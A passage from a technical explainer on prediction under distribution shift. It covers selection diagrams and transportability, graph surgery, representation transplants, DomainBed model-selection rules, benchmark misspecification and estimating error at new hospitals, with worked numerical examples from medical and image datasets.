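Rough values of γ′ and C_ker may be enough to choose the predictor. In the example with two inputs, ignoring X2 is optimal whenever γ′ × C_ker is at least 0.5, so γ′ = 4 with C_ker = 1 gives the same rule as γ′ = 10 with C_ker = 3. But the guarantee depends on their exact values. If the coefficient of X2 could be as large as 2 rather than 1, the worst-case error of that rule would be 17.25 instead of 5.25.

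The line between seen and unseen directions is also less clear in data than in the theory. If the mean of X2 differed by 0.01 between two training environments, X2 would count as seen, and its coefficient would be identifiable with unlimited data. But with 10,000 examples from each environment, sampling noise could easily change the estimated coefficient by more than 1. It would be safer to treat X2 as unseen, which requires deciding how small a shift to ignore.

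Unlabelled inputs from the new environment can show which inputs have shifted and by how much, so nobody has to guess γ′ or R. Kostin and colleagues propose using the second moment of the test inputs as M_test. This bound is safe but loose, because it includes the inputs' ordinary variation. In the example, X2 has a mean square of 1 in the reference environment and 5 after the shift. Subtracting the reference value gives the correct value of 4.

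Unlabelled inputs give no information about C_ker, because X2 has the same distribution in every row of the table. After a shift of 2, however, the average of Y − X1 is twice the true coefficient of X2, so 25 labelled examples would be enough to estimate this coefficient to within about 0.22, with 95% confidence. This assumes that the shift acted only on the inputs.

That assumption can matter more than the size of the shift. In the job-training example, the training regions differed in motivation. If average attendance in a new region is 5 units higher because people there are more motivated, the rule with weight 3 has an error of 5 and the causal rule has an error of 105. If attendance is 5 units higher because of a free bus service, the errors are reversed. Attendance has the same distribution in both cases, so choosing between the rules without earnings data requires knowing why attendance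 is higher.

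## Selection diagrams: stating by hand which mechanisms change

In the job-training example, motivation and free buses both raise attendance, but through different equations. Pearl and Bareinboim (2014), in *External Validity*, offer a way to write down which equations may differ between the source population, which supplied the data, and the target population, where people want to use the results. They start from a causal graph, where each arrow runs from a direct cause to its effect. They then add a square node pointing to each variable whose equation or noise may differ between the two populations. This is called a selection diagram.

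Invariant causal prediction assumes that only the equation for Y is fixed, whereas in a selection diagram the user decides for each variable, including Y, whether its equation may change. The marks show where a change may occur but not how large it may be, so they don't replace numerical bounds like those in anchor regression.

### Computing a disease rate for a new population

Suppose a hospital wants to know how common a disease will be among patients in another city. Age influences the disease, and the disease influences a test result. The patients in the new city are older, so age gets a mark. In the source city, a quarter of the patients are older, and the disease rate is 10% in younger patients and 30% in older ones, so the overall rate is 15%.

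Whether the age-specific rates carry over depends on the paths from the mark to the disease. The only path runs through age, and comparing patients of the same age blocks it. Once we know a patient's age, their city therefore tells us nothing more about their risk. With a star for the target population, the overall rate there is

P*(disease) = Σ P(disease | age) · P*(age), summed over the age groups.

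The first factor comes from the source data, and the second requires only a count of the new patients by age. If 60% of them are older, the rate is 0.4 × 10% + 0.6 × 30% = 22%. Pearl and Bareinboim use the same reweighting to estimate a treatment's effect in New York from a trial in Los Angeles, in an example where New Yorkers are older.

More complicated graphs can require many steps. *Generalised Transportability via Causal Abstractions* (2026) notes that a set of rules called the do-calculus always either produces a formula or shows that the diagram's assumptions allow none. It also points out that the standard theory requires both populations to have the same variables and the same graph. If doctors in the new city base their decisions on something that doctors in the old city ignore, the graphs differ.

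### A missing mark is the strong claim

A mark means only that a mechanism might differ between the two populations, so adding one assumes very little. A user who omits the mark is claiming that the mechanism is identical in both. *Generalizing Causal Decision-Making* (2026) still follows this convention.

The figure of 22% relied on the disease being unmarked in the diagram. If the rate in older patients in the new city is 50%, the overall rate is 0.4 × 10% + 0.6 × 50% = 34%. Nobody could detect this error from the source data, because they are the same whether the rate in the new city's older patients is 30% or 50%.

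Suppose the user is unsure about the older patients and adds the mark. Their rate could then be anything from 0% to 100%, so the overall rate could be anything from 4% to 64%. *Partial Transportability for Domain Generalization* (Jalaldoust, Bellot and Bareinboim, 2025) develops a general method for estimating such worst-case limits. Pearl and Bareinboim note that if every variable has a mark, data from one population give no information about the other.

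Unlabelled data from the new city can show that something has changed, but not where the missing mark belongs. Suppose that 30% of older patients in the source city have the disease, and that the test detects 90% of cases and wrongly flags 10% of healthy people, so 34% of older patients test positive. In the new city, 50% test positive. If the test works as before and the disease rate has risen to 50%, an older patient who tests positive has a 90% chance of having the disease. But the disease rate could still be 30%, with a laboratory that wrongly flags 33% of healthy people, in which case the chance is 54%. A predictor trained in the source city gives 79% in both cases.

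Pearl and Bareinboim give a similar example in which researchers record language skills instead of age. The skills only reflect age and do not affect how people respond to treatment. If New Yorkers have different skills because they learn languages earlier, the average treatment effect is the same as in Los Angeles. If they have different skills because they are older, the effect may need adjusting, even though the recorded data can be the same in both cases.

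### Removing a mechanism without discarding the variable

*A Universal Hierarchy of Shift-Stable Distributions* (Subbaswamy, Chen and Saria, 2019) cites a model that learned that asthma lowers the risk of dying from pneumonia. The hospital that supplied its training data had often sent asthmatic patients straight to intensive care. Using the model to decide whom to admit would have been dangerous, because asthmatic patients would not yet have received that care when the decision was made.

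*Preventing Failures Due to Dataset Shift* (Subbaswamy, Schulam and Saria, 2018) uses selection diagrams to avoid failures when the data distribution changes. In its main example, doctors want to diagnose lung cancer from chest pain and aspirin use. Smoking, which the records omit, raises the risk of cancer and also leads doctors to prescribe aspirin. Cancer causes chest pain, and aspirin relieves it. Hospitals differ in how they prescribe aspirin to smokers, so aspirin is marked in the diagram as a variable whose mechanism changes.

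Feature selection fails here because the only stable choice is to use neither aspirin nor chest pain and predict the same risk for everyone. Arrows from smoking and from the mark meet at aspirin, which blocks the path from the mark through smoking to cancer. Conditioning on aspirin, or on an effect of it such as chest pain, opens that path, so using either as a feature links the mark to cancer.

Their alternative, graph surgery, has three steps:

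1. Write the joint distribution as a product with one factor for each mechanism.
2. Delete the factors of the marked variables.
3. Compute the prediction from the remaining factors, if the source data determine it. Try this with every set of unmarked features and keep the version that predicts best on held-out source data.

In the example, the predicted probability of cancer is proportional to P(cancer) · P(pain | cancer, aspirin). The method still takes into account that aspirin relieves pain, but no longer treats aspirin as a sign of smoking.

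For example, suppose 10% of patients have lung cancer. Among patients taking aspirin, 40% of those with cancer and 10% of those without it have chest pain. The table shows the probability of cancer for a patient who takes aspirin and has chest pain.

| Hospital | Aspirin use with and without cancer | True probability | Ordinary predictor | Graph surgery |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training hospital | 60% and 20% | 57% | 57% | 31% |
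| Prescribes regardless of smoking | 20% and 20% | 31% | 57% | 31% |
| Prescribes less to smokers | 10% and 20% | 18% | 57% | 31% |

Graph surgery gives the same answer at every hospital, but that answer is exactly right at only one of them. At the training hospital, the method discards real information about who smokes.

### The cost in accuracy

The 2018 paper tested graph surgery on the Washington bicycle rentals, holding out one season at a time. The researchers drew a plausible diagram with marks on temperature, humidity and wind speed. Graph surgery had the lowest squared error in three of eight tests. Its average error over all eight was 34.7, much lower than the 38.3 of a method that only selects features, but slightly higher than the 33.9 of least squares, which ignores the shift between seasons, and the 33.5 of anchor regression.

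Subbaswamy, Chen and Saria used the same data to compare a model with all features and a stable one with only humidity and wind speed. In the season used for training, the median error was 37 with all features and 41 for the stable model. In other seasons, the averages were 51 and 58. However, the errors in other seasons spanned a range of 105 for the model with all features and only 35 for the stable one. The stable model was therefore worse in a typical new season but much more predictable. (The researchers had chosen its features using held-out data from all seasons, which a team facing a new season would not have.)

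Some of this loss of accuracy is avoidable, because a stable predictor can use features other than causes. Jalaldoust and colleagues simulate a target population where predicting Y from its direct causes gives an error of 20%. Adding a feature with a marked mechanism raises the error to 49%, although the same combination had an error of at most 4% in the source populations. Predicting from an effect of Y with an unmarked mechanism alone gives an error of 4%. In their equations this effect copies Y 90% of the time, so the error cannot exceed 10%, however the marked mechanisms change.

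### Too few marks and too many

*I-SPEC* (Subbaswamy and Saria, 2020) compared three ways of placing marks when predicting deaths in intensive care. Subbaswamy and Saria used records of 24,787 patients from three hospitals and trained on those from the largest. To create a harmful shift, they added an artificial variable for the time of laboratory tests. Deaths were associated with morning tests at the first hospital and night tests at the third, and had no link to test timing at the second.

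The researchers learned a partial causal graph from the data, in which up to 12 variables might have mechanisms that differ between hospitals. One model ignored these differences, and another guarded against all of them. For the third, the researchers marked only test timing and type of admission as differences to guard against. They reasoned that administrative habits should not affect a patient's predicted risk, but changes in physiology should.

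The table gives each model's median score for ranking patients by risk. A score of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect.

| Marks | Training hospital | Second hospital | Third hospital |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.88 | 0.86 | 0.80 |
| Two chosen mechanisms | 0.83 | 0.87 | 0.82 |
| All possible differences | 0.69 | 0.73 | 0.72 |

Marking everything hurt performance more than marking nothing, even at the hospital where the artificial link had reversed. This result comes from only one shift, and a stronger one could have hurt the unmarked model more. The small gain from the two chosen marks is also somewhat optimistic, because the researchers used data from all three hospitals to learn the graph.

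Unnecessary marks lowered the score at the training hospital from 0.83 to 0.69, so a team could notice the drop before using the model anywhere else. A missing mark does not lower the score there and may even raise it. A team that chooses between diagrams by source accuracy will therefore tend to mark too few mechanisms.

### Comparing disease rates before relying on them

*Considerations for Distribution Shift Robustness of Diagnostic Models in Healthcare* (Blaas, Goliński and colleagues, 2024) studies diagnosis from electrocardiograms (ECGs). Age affects both heart disease and the ECG. If only the mix of ages changes, a predictor that uses the ECG and age is stable, but one that uses only the ECG generally is not. If age and disease are merely correlated and this correlation changes, however, adding age can make predictions worse.

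To find out which case applied, they compared disease rates within four age groups between the source and target data. The rates stayed roughly constant as the share of patients over 74 rose from 25% to 90%. Adding age to the predictor then made little difference, though it helped slightly for some diagnoses.

The comparison is a sensible step, but in this study it could hardly have failed. The researchers created the target data by sampling patients of different ages from a single test set, so the rates within each age group had to agree apart from chance. The comparison also did not check the other mechanism that must stay the same, which is how the ECG depends on disease and age.

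A check on real target patients can be small. Diagnoses for 100 randomly chosen older patients would give the disease rate among all older target patients to within about 10 percentage points, enough to tell 30% from 50%. Narrowing this to 3 points would take about 900 patients.

### Can medical knowledge stand in for target data?

Blaas and colleagues suggest relying on medical knowledge when there are no target data. For example, doctors might know that the probability of a heart condition at a given age is the same in two countries.

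Another example in their paper shows why this is risky. A high body mass index can cause thickening of the heart muscle. Suppose that among older patients in both countries, this condition affects 20% of those with a normal index and 60% of those with a high one. If a quarter of older patients in the first country and three quarters in the second have a high index, the rates among older patients are 30% and 50%. The biology is the same in both countries, but the age-specific rate differs as much as in the earlier example, where the overall rate turned out to be 34% instead of 22%.

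Medical knowledge can support the claim that a disease develops in the same way everywhere, given all its causes. But an age-specific rate also depends on how common the unrecorded causes are, who reaches the hospital, and how doctors define the diagnosis. Reweighting by both age and body mass index gives the correct 50%, but only if someone thinks to add the index to the diagram with a mark. Medical knowledge is therefore useful for showing where a mark belongs, but rarely enough to justify leaving one out. If that knowledge consists of published disease rates by age from both countries, it is target data that someone else collected.

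### Images, text and representation transplants

Nobody can draw a useful causal graph over the pixels of an X-ray. One can treat the whole image as a single variable, as Blaas and colleagues do with the ECG, but marking that variable as liable to change then applies to everything in the image. Subbaswamy and Saria describe a pneumonia classifier that did worse at other hospitals, where the X-rays differed in style, including the small inlaid labels that showed their orientation. Marking the image to allow for new labels would also mark the appearance of the lungs as unstable, and the classifier would have nothing stable to base a diagnosis on.

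Jalaldoust and Bareinboim propose "representation transplants" for such inputs. Their graph has only three variables: the input X, the label Y and a hidden variable U that influences both. Prediction then has two steps, inferring U from X and predicting Y from X and U. Only the first step may change between environments.

In their running example, people with different moral values answer questions about dilemmas. Suppose half of the source panel judges a question by outcomes and half by rules, and that 80% of the first group and 20% of the second say yes. The best prediction of the overall share saying yes is 50%. In a new panel where 90% judge by outcomes, it would be 74%. But if 60% of the first group and 40% of the second said yes, the source prediction would still be 50%, while the new one would be 58%. The source data therefore limit the possible predictions for the new panel but don't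 determine which one is right.

The method uses an adversary to search through such possibilities for a plausible new environment in which the current classifier does badly. A trained network, which stays fixed during the search, turns each input into a list of numbers. The adversary changes this list with a linear operation, the transplant, which alters what the numbers imply about U but not how Y depends on X and U. The learner then adjusts the classifier to do as well as possible in the worst environment found so far, and the two steps repeat until the worst-case risk stabilizes.

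The guarantee of the lowest worst-case risk relies on five assumptions:

- The three-variable graph is correct in every environment.
- The label has two values and there are finitely many possible inputs.
- Some grouping of U's values exists for which the second step is the same everywhere.
- Both steps are simple functions of linear combinations of the network's numbers.
- Transplanted inputs correspond to inputs that can occur in the other environment, which nobody can check for the target.

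The third assumption amounts to leaving Y unmarked in a selection diagram, so the method still requires a strong claim about the label, even though it doesn't require drawing a graph over pixels.

The most striking result is on Colored MNIST, where the new method was right 76% of the time after the link between colour and label reversed, compared with about 10% for 14 other methods. All settings were chosen without data from the reversed environment. However, many versions of the classifier saved during training misclassified 35–42% of source images but only 22–30% of reversed ones. A classifier that used only shape would err equally often on both, so these versions seem to rely on the opposite of the colour rule, which helps when colours reverse but is not invariance to colour.

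The theory may not explain the result either. By the paper's count, transplants with the required properties can exist in this experiment only if U has at most 32 categories, but the error in the reversed environment stayed low even when U had up to 113.

On ordinary image collections, the differences were small. The method averaged 84.6% accuracy on PACS, while ERM averaged 85.5%. On OfficeHome, which has 65 kinds of object in four visual styles, the method averaged 69.3%, ERM 66.5%, and the best other method 68.7%. Jalaldoust and Bareinboim suspect that drawing style in PACS partly affects which label fits a picture, which would violate the third assumption. Their estimates matched the main assumptions on a dataset of moral dilemmas that they had designed to satisfy those assumptions.

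People can do without the diagram if they have some labelled target data. One method in *Adapting, Fast and Slow* (2025) builds candidate predictors from source data alone and uses held-out target data to choose among them.

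## DomainBed: choosing a model without data from the test environment

The methods in the preceding sections have parameters that the user must set, such as λ in IRM, γ in anchor regression or α in quantile risk minimization. Training a neural network also requires choosing a learning rate and how long to train. These choices can matter as much as the choice of method. With a very small λ, IRM is practically the same as ERM, and with a very large one, the trained network may give the same output for every input.

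Practitioners cannot choose λ by minimizing training error, because that error is lowest at λ = 0. Nor can they compare values of the IRM objective across λ, because each λ defines a different objective. Training error also can't determine when to stop training, since longer training usually lowers it whether or not the closer fit carries over to new data. Practitioners therefore train several candidates and compare them on data not used in training. In ordinary machine learning, this data can come from the same source as the training data, but here it would have to come from the test environment.

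Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz (2020), in *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization*, argue that choosing a method's settings is a learning problem "at least as hard as fitting the model" and requires its own assumptions about how the test environment relates to the training ones. They consider a method incomplete without a rule for choosing its settings, and they built a benchmark, DomainBed, to compare such rules. Both had helped invent IRM, so they had no obvious reason to favour ERM.

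### Three rules and what they assume

The simplest rule is to set aside some examples from every training environment, pool them, and pick the candidate model that is most accurate on them. This assumes that test examples will resemble training examples.

Another rule is cross-validation across environments, as in anchor regression. For each combination of settings, one leaves out each training environment in turn, trains on the others, measures accuracy on the one left out, and averages the results. One then trains a final model on all the training environments with the best settings. This rule assumes that training and test environments are drawn from one distribution Q, and the goal is the best average performance over Q.

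One can also pick the candidate that is most accurate on labelled examples from the test environment. This needs no assumption about how environments relate, but it uses data the methods are supposed to do without. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz do not accept it as valid benchmarking and report it only for comparison. They limit it to 20 candidates per method, all trained for a fixed number of steps, and measure the chosen candidate's accuracy on other examples from the same environment, so any improvement comes from information about the environment rather than luck with particular images.

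### The main results

The first version of DomainBed compared nine methods on seven image datasets. In each dataset, the researchers held out one environment at a time for testing and trained on the others. They tried 20 random combinations of settings for each method and test environment and repeated the whole study three times, training 45,900 networks in total.

Two of the datasets are variants of MNIST, one with coloured digits and one with rotated digits. The others include PACS, whose environments are photographs, paintings, cartoons and sketches, and TerraIncognita, a set of wildlife photographs from Beery, Van Horn and Perona's study. The table shows average test accuracy. CORAL matches the means and covariances of the learned features across environments.

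| Selection rule | ERM, all datasets | IRM, all datasets | CORAL, all datasets | ERM, Colored MNIST | IRM, Colored MNIST |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training environments | 67.0% | 66.0% | 67.2% | 52.0% | 51.8% |
| Leave one environment out | 63.8% | 62.9% | 63.9% | 34.2% | 36.3% |
| Test environment | 68.9% | 69.2% | 69.1% | 58.5% | 70.2% |

None of the eight other methods beat ERM's average by more than one point under any rule. ERM also beat the best previously published results on the four datasets where Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz compared them, for example with 85.7% against 84.5% on PACS. They attribute this mainly to a larger network, more varied distortions of the training images and careful tuning. Earlier papers had often compared new methods with a weaker version of ERM. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz point out that the other methods might gain from the same improvements. But in their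 experiments, where every method had these improvements, the previously reported advantage over ERM disappeared.

### Colored MNIST under each rule

IRM has a large advantage on Colored MNIST only in the last row of the table. Zhang, Dullerud and colleagues (2021) note in *An Empirical Framework for Domain Generalization in Clinical Settings* that the original experiment also used the test environment for tuning.

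DomainBed uses each of the three Colored MNIST environments once for testing and trains on the other two. Colour agrees with the label in 90%, 80% and 10% of their images. When the third environment, where the correlation is reversed, is among the training data, colour is an unreliable predictor and even ERM should rely on shape. When it is the test environment, colour predicts the label better than shape in both training environments. A classifier that uses shape when tested on the first two environments and colour when tested on the third would have accuracies of about 75%, 75% and 10%, which average 53%. This is close to the 52% that ERM and IRM achieved with validation on the training environments. *Target Conditioned Representation Independence (TCRI); From Domain-Invariant to Domain-General Representations* (2022) reports the same pattern for its baseline methods, which did well in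 two environments and failed in the reversed one.

On held-out images from the 90% and 80% environments, a colour classifier is right 85% of the time and a shape classifier at most 75%. If λ is large enough for IRM to discard colour, as it is meant to, validation accuracy falls by about ten points, so the rule rejects that λ.

Leaving one environment out does not help, because there are only two training environments. IRM then trains on a single environment, where its condition has no effect, so the comparison cannot show which λ works. The rule can even do harm when colour is linked to the label in opposite ways in the two environments. A network that learned colour in one is then right only 10–20% of the time in the other, so settings under which it learns almost nothing score higher, at 50%. If the rule picks such settings, the three test accuracies would be about 50%, 50% and 10%, or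 37% on average, which probably explains the 34% and 36% in the table. On the other six datasets, ERM lost only 0.8 points when the researchers left out an environment instead of validating on the training ones.

When models are chosen using data from the test environment, IRM's overall average is slightly higher than ERM's, but only because of Colored MNIST. Without that dataset, IRM's average is 1.8 points lower than ERM's.

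With ten labelled images from the reversed environment, a shape classifier that is right 75% of the time would have a more than 99.9% chance of outscoring a colour classifier that is right 10% of the time. The rule can therefore still reveal which feature to use when it is limited to 20 candidates. For the same reason, a team that can label ten images from the new environment should do so before tuning λ.

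### Results in 2025 and 2026

A later DomainBed table excludes the two MNIST variants and reports average accuracy over five datasets as 63.3% for ERM, 61.6% for IRM and 64.6% for CORAL. These results come from networks and training methods of around 2020, but papers still reprint results from that time. *Robust Domain Generalization under Divergent Marginal and Conditional Distributions* (2026), for example, reprints accuracies on PACS of 85.5% for ERM, 83.5% for IRM and 86.2% for CORAL.

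Differences of this size may not hold when the experiments are rerun. *Common Principal Component Networks for Domain Generalization* (2026) gives both published and reproduced results. On TerraIncognita, ERM rose from 46.1% in the published results to 49.0% in the reproduced ones, while CORAL fell from 47.6% to 41.6%, so CORAL went from 1.5 points ahead of ERM to 7.4 points behind. On OfficeHome, CORAL's lead shrank from 2.2 points to 0.2. On PACS, *Learning Subset-Shared Invariances for Domain Generalization with Mixture-of-Experts* (2026) reports 83.8% for ERM, 83.5% for CORAL, 81.1% for IRM and 85.5% for Fishr, a method that compares training gradients between environments.

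Newer methods report gains over ERM. *Connecting Domains and Contrasting Samples* (2025) raises accuracy on TerraIncognita from 47.8% to 53.7%, although the best earlier method had already reached 52.9%. But according to a passage quoted in *Domain Generalization Under Posterior Drift* (2025), a more thoroughly tuned version of ERM, called ERM++, outperformed all recent methods on DomainBed.

The results also depend on the pretrained network. *Structure-agnostic Causal Representation Learning* (2026) reports average gains of 2.1 to 4.2 points on three datasets. But with the whole network retrained, its method was 95.0% accurate on the photographs in PACS, compared with 95.1% for ERM and 95.2% for IRM. The paper notes that the network had originally been trained on similar photographs, which left little to gain. *Domain Generalization via Text-Anchored Information Bottleneck* (2026) finds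 that methods designed for one type of pretrained network do worse with another.

The largest improvements have come from pretraining on web data. In *When Should We Intervene at Test Time?* (2026), a large version of CLIP, which is trained to match web images with their captions, reaches 98.5% on PACS without any labels from the test environments. *CrossFlowDG* (2026) describes parts of the older benchmarks as nearly saturated and TerraIncognita as the hardest of the four it uses.

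### A validation environment closer to deployment

A team may have labelled data from an environment that is neither one it trained on nor the one where it will use the model. Zhang and colleagues tested whether such data can help choose settings. They compared eight methods on two tasks, one using chest X-rays from four sources and the other predicting death in hospital from the records of 30,680 intensive-care patients in the United States.

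On the original X-rays, no method consistently beat ERM. On the original patient records, ERM ranked patients in the test region as well as a model trained there, so there was no harmful shift to protect against. A stronger invariance penalty could significantly reduce performance on these records.

The researchers then created a harmful shift by adding a feature that copied the outcome with errors. In one version, the copy was wrong for 0%, 10% and 20% of patients in the three training regions and for 90% in the test region. In the validation region, made up of hospitals with no recorded location, it was wrong for half the patients, so it carried no information. The table gives the ranking score, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

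| Method | Settings chosen on training regions | Settings chosen on validation region |
|---|---|---|
| ERM | 0.31 | 0.68 |
| IRM | 0.35 | 0.73 |
| CORAL | 0.36 | 0.69 |

ERM without the added feature scored about 0.87. Using the validation region to choose the settings raised ERM's score by 0.37, far more than the gain of about 0.05 from replacing ERM with IRM. In another version, the researchers added outcome-linked noise to each patient's weight. When this link was very strong, using the validation region raised ERM's score only from 0.21 to 0.49, which is no better than guessing.

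This approach requires knowing a lot about deployment. The researchers knew which feature would become unreliable and placed the validation region between the training and test regions. A hospital would have to know that deployment differs from training in the same respect and direction as its validation data does. If the copied feature were perfectly reliable in the new hospital, selection on the validation region would have favoured a model that ignores an excellent predictor.

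Knowing the direction of a shift is still not enough if its size is unknown. In *Robustness May Be More Brittle Than We Think*, Li, Hong and colleagues (2023) trained networks on clean digits and digits with a little random noise, using ERM and more than 20 other methods, and tested them at ten levels of noise. The table shows three methods with a small network. For each method, the researchers selected the models that did best at level 4. CAD removes information about the environment from the learned features, and Mixup trains on blends of examples from different environments.

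| Method | Noise level 4 | Level 5 | Level 6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 77.8% | 47.7% | 26.5% |
| CAD | 94.1% | 78.7% | 58.6% |
| Mixup | 93.2% | 84.1% | 69.2% |

A team with validation data from level 4 would choose CAD, although Mixup is about 11 points more accurate at level 6. Validation data from a stronger shift are not always safer. Networks trained on clean and very noisy digits stayed accurate at the noise levels in between, but the same approach failed with photographs that the researchers had made darker and grainier. Networks trained on the clean and the darkest photographs did significantly worse under mild shifts and lost accuracy on clean images. A validation environment is therefore good evidence of accuracy under shifts of about its own size. Using it for weaker or stronger shifts requires an assumption about how accuracy changes with the size of the shift.

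### Whether the benchmarks contain the relevant shifts

ERM's strong results might be due to the datasets. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz noted that in every dataset except Colored MNIST, the environment changes what the images look like but probably not how labels depend on them. Invariance methods are designed for environments where a misleading feature stops predicting the label. If a benchmark has no such environment, ignoring the feature doesn't improve accuracy.

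Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues (2025), in *Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?*, derive necessary and sufficient conditions for a shift to expose reliance on spurious features. Colored MNIST can illustrate the idea. Suppose a classifier follows colour in a share k of cases and shape in the rest. Colour is right 85% of the time in training, and shape is right 75% of the time everywhere. If colour is right q% of the time in the test environment, the accuracies are

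training: 75 + 10k, test: 75 + (q − 75)k.

At q = 80, relying more on colour increases both training and test accuracy, even though colour has become less reliable. At q = 60, each point of training accuracy gained this way lowers test accuracy by 1.5 points. Relying on colour therefore reduces test accuracy once the link between colour and label becomes weak enough, even if the link does not reverse. *On Domain Generalization Datasets as Proxy Benchmarks for Causal Representation Learning*, by Salaudeen, gives an earlier version of the criterion, which likewise requires the misleading correlation to reverse or become sufficiently weak relative to the noise.

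Researchers call it "accuracy on the line" when models that are more accurate in training environments are also more accurate in test environments. Salaudeen and colleagues show that this pattern disappears when their conditions hold. They checked leading datasets, including ones from DomainBed and WILDS, and found that most show the pattern. They call such datasets misspecified, meaning unsuitable for measuring robustness to spurious correlations.

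When models that are more accurate on the training environments are also more accurate on the test environment, choosing the model that does best on the training environments is a good rule, and ERM is hard to beat. This helps to explain the DomainBed results. On Colored MNIST, where q = 10 in the reversed environment, the same rule chooses the worst classifier. ERM's success on the other datasets is therefore weak evidence about how well invariance methods work under harmful shifts.

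The objection does not show that those methods work, however. Colored MNIST and the altered patient records do contain harmful shifts, and the methods still did badly on them when the researchers chose settings using the training environments. The other datasets are also "misspecified" only for one purpose. A team that expects conditions like those in PACS needs to know that ERM does well there. *OoD-Bench* (2022) recommends testing methods both on datasets where mainly the kinds of input change and on datasets where mainly the correlations change.

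An example from medical imaging shows what a more suitable test could look like. Stanford HAI's *Better Benchmarks for Safety-Critical AI Applications* (2025) describes a classifier that used chest tubes as a clue to detect collapsed lungs. Doctors insert these tubes after the diagnosis, so patients who still need a diagnosis don't have them. A test set of untreated patients would expose the classifier's reliance on the tubes. Salaudeen and colleagues suggest looking for such changes in naturally occurring data, for example from before and during a pandemic.

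Accuracy on the line is an imperfect diagnostic. According to *Accuracy on the wrong line*, noisy data combined with irrelevant features can also make test accuracy fall as training accuracy rises, so a negative relation does not prove that a spurious feature is responsible. An overall positive relation can hide failures. In *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations*, Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues (2025) searched standard test sets for groups of examples on which models with higher training-environment accuracy did worse. Some of these groups made up more than half of the test set. In one example, described in MIT IMES's *Why it’s critical to move beyond overly aggregated machine-learning metrics*, chest X-ray models with better overall performance did worse for patients with pleural conditions or an enlarged central chest cavity. Such a search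 will find some groups by chance, so the size of the groups is better evidence of a problem than the fact that they exist.

Both checks need labelled test data and many trained models. They can help people design a benchmark, but a team cannot use them to predict whether a particular new hospital will fall on the line.

### Environments that pretraining has already covered

Benchmarks such as PACS hold out one environment, such as sketches, during training and treat it as unseen at test time. But a model pretrained on web images has probably seen sketches already. *Rethinking the Evaluation Protocol of Domain Generalization* (2023) identified pretrained weights as a gap in DomainBed's rules, and *Domain Generalization in-the-Wild* (2025) suggests that the pretraining data may include images like those in the standard test environments.

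For *In Search of Forgotten Domain Generalization* (2024), Mayilvahanan, Zimmermann and colleagues labelled 19,000 web images and 12,000 benchmark images by hand, separating natural images, mostly photographs, from renditions such as drawings and paintings. Using classifiers based on these labels, they found that at least 7.9% of a collection of 200 million web images, or about 16 million, were renditions. The figure for ImageNet, the standard training set of the previous decade, was 0.4%.

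They then trained CLIP from scratch on three sets of 57 million images. The table gives accuracy on test sets from which they had removed images of the wrong kind.

| Training images | Natural test images | Renditions |
|---|---|---|
| Natural only | 39.7% | 17.8% |
| Natural, with 13 million replaced by renditions | 39.0% | 40.8% |
| Random web images | 37.0% | 39.6% |

Without renditions in training, accuracy on renditions fell by more than half, while accuracy on natural images barely changed. On most rendition test sets, CLIP trained on natural images reached only about 40% of the accuracy of CLIP trained on random web images. This ratio remained stable between 4 million and 57 million training images, so adding more natural images within this range did not make up for the missing renditions. Removing near-duplicates of test images is not enough to exclude renditions, since a dataset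 that an earlier study had cleaned this way still contained at least 6.4% renditions.

Pretraining adds environments to E_tr. CLIP's 98.5% accuracy on PACS makes it useful for classifying sketches, but is little evidence of how well it does in environments that are rare on the web. *SHED* (2026) reports that CLIP, without further training, is right 82.4% of the time on OfficeHome, whose environments are visual styles, but only 33.4% of the time on TerraIncognita, whose environments are camera locations. An older network trained by ERM on photographs from the other locations reaches 46–49% on TerraIncognita.

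Li and colleagues found a similar weakness with noisy digits. They trained a simple classifier on CLIP's features, using clean digits, and it did as well on clean images as a network trained from scratch. At the lowest noise level, one version was already more than 40 points behind that network. They suspect that CLIP's training data rarely included this type of noise.

### Estimating error before deployment

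A team that can obtain a little data from the new environment can use it to estimate a model's error there. A small labelled sample is the most direct source, but as with the held-out cameras, the team must not also use it to choose the model. Suppose each of 20 candidates is right 70% of the time, and the team tests them all on the same 100 labelled cases. If their mistakes are unrelated, the best will appear to be right about 79% of the time.

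Often the only data available from the test environment are unlabelled. Several methods try to predict a model's accuracy from such data, and *ODP-Bench* (2025) provides 1,444 trained models for comparing these methods. According to the paper, the methods' limits are still not well understood.

*Beyond the Training Distribution* (Ulichney and Coston, 2026) considers a case where even the source data are incomplete. A hospital may know whether a patient has a certain heart problem only if a doctor ordered the test for it. Suppose a model is wrong for 5% of younger patients and 25% of older ones. At the source hospital, 20% of patients are older, and doctors test 90% of the younger patients but only 30% of the older ones. At the new hospital, 60% of patients are older.

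| Estimate of the model's error at the new hospital | Result |
|---|---|
| Error among tested source patients | 6.5% |
| Corrected only for who was tested | 9.0% |
| Corrected only for the difference in age | 11.7% |
| Corrected for both | 17.0% |

Only the last figure is right. To obtain it with many features instead of just age, Ulichney and Coston first train a model to predict the loss for each kind of patient. They average these predictions over the unlabelled patients at the new hospital, then correct the average using the tested source patients, weighted to resemble the new hospital's patients as a group. The correction makes the estimate less sensitive to mistakes in the models, because the remaining bias depends on products of their errors, and the product of two 10% errors is only 1%.

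The method rests on four assumptions:

- Among source patients with the same features, whether a patient was tested is unrelated to the outcome.
- Patients with the same features have the same distribution of outcomes at both hospitals.
- Every kind of source patient has some chance of being tested.
- No kind of patient is vastly more common at the new hospital than at the source hospital.

In experiments with real patient features and simulated outcomes, the method had less bias than three alternatives at all three hospitals whose patients differed from the source. With real outcomes, nobody could check the estimates, because the outcomes of untested patients are unknown. The corrections still made a practical difference for a blood marker of heart failure, where the method's error estimates at two of the three hospitals were significantly higher than the error among tested source patients.

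Ulichney and Coston also simulated increasingly severe violations of each assumption. The estimate remained unbiased when some kinds of patients had little chance of being tested, and it was the least biased of the methods compared when the two patient populations became very different. But its bias, like that of every other method they tried, grew when a hidden variable affected both testing and outcomes, or when the relation between features and outcomes changed. These last two violations concern the first two assumptions, which cannot be tested directly with the available data.

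The second assumption is itself an invariance across environments. It fails in world B of the coat-colour example, where the method would estimate an error of 5% instead of the true 95%.
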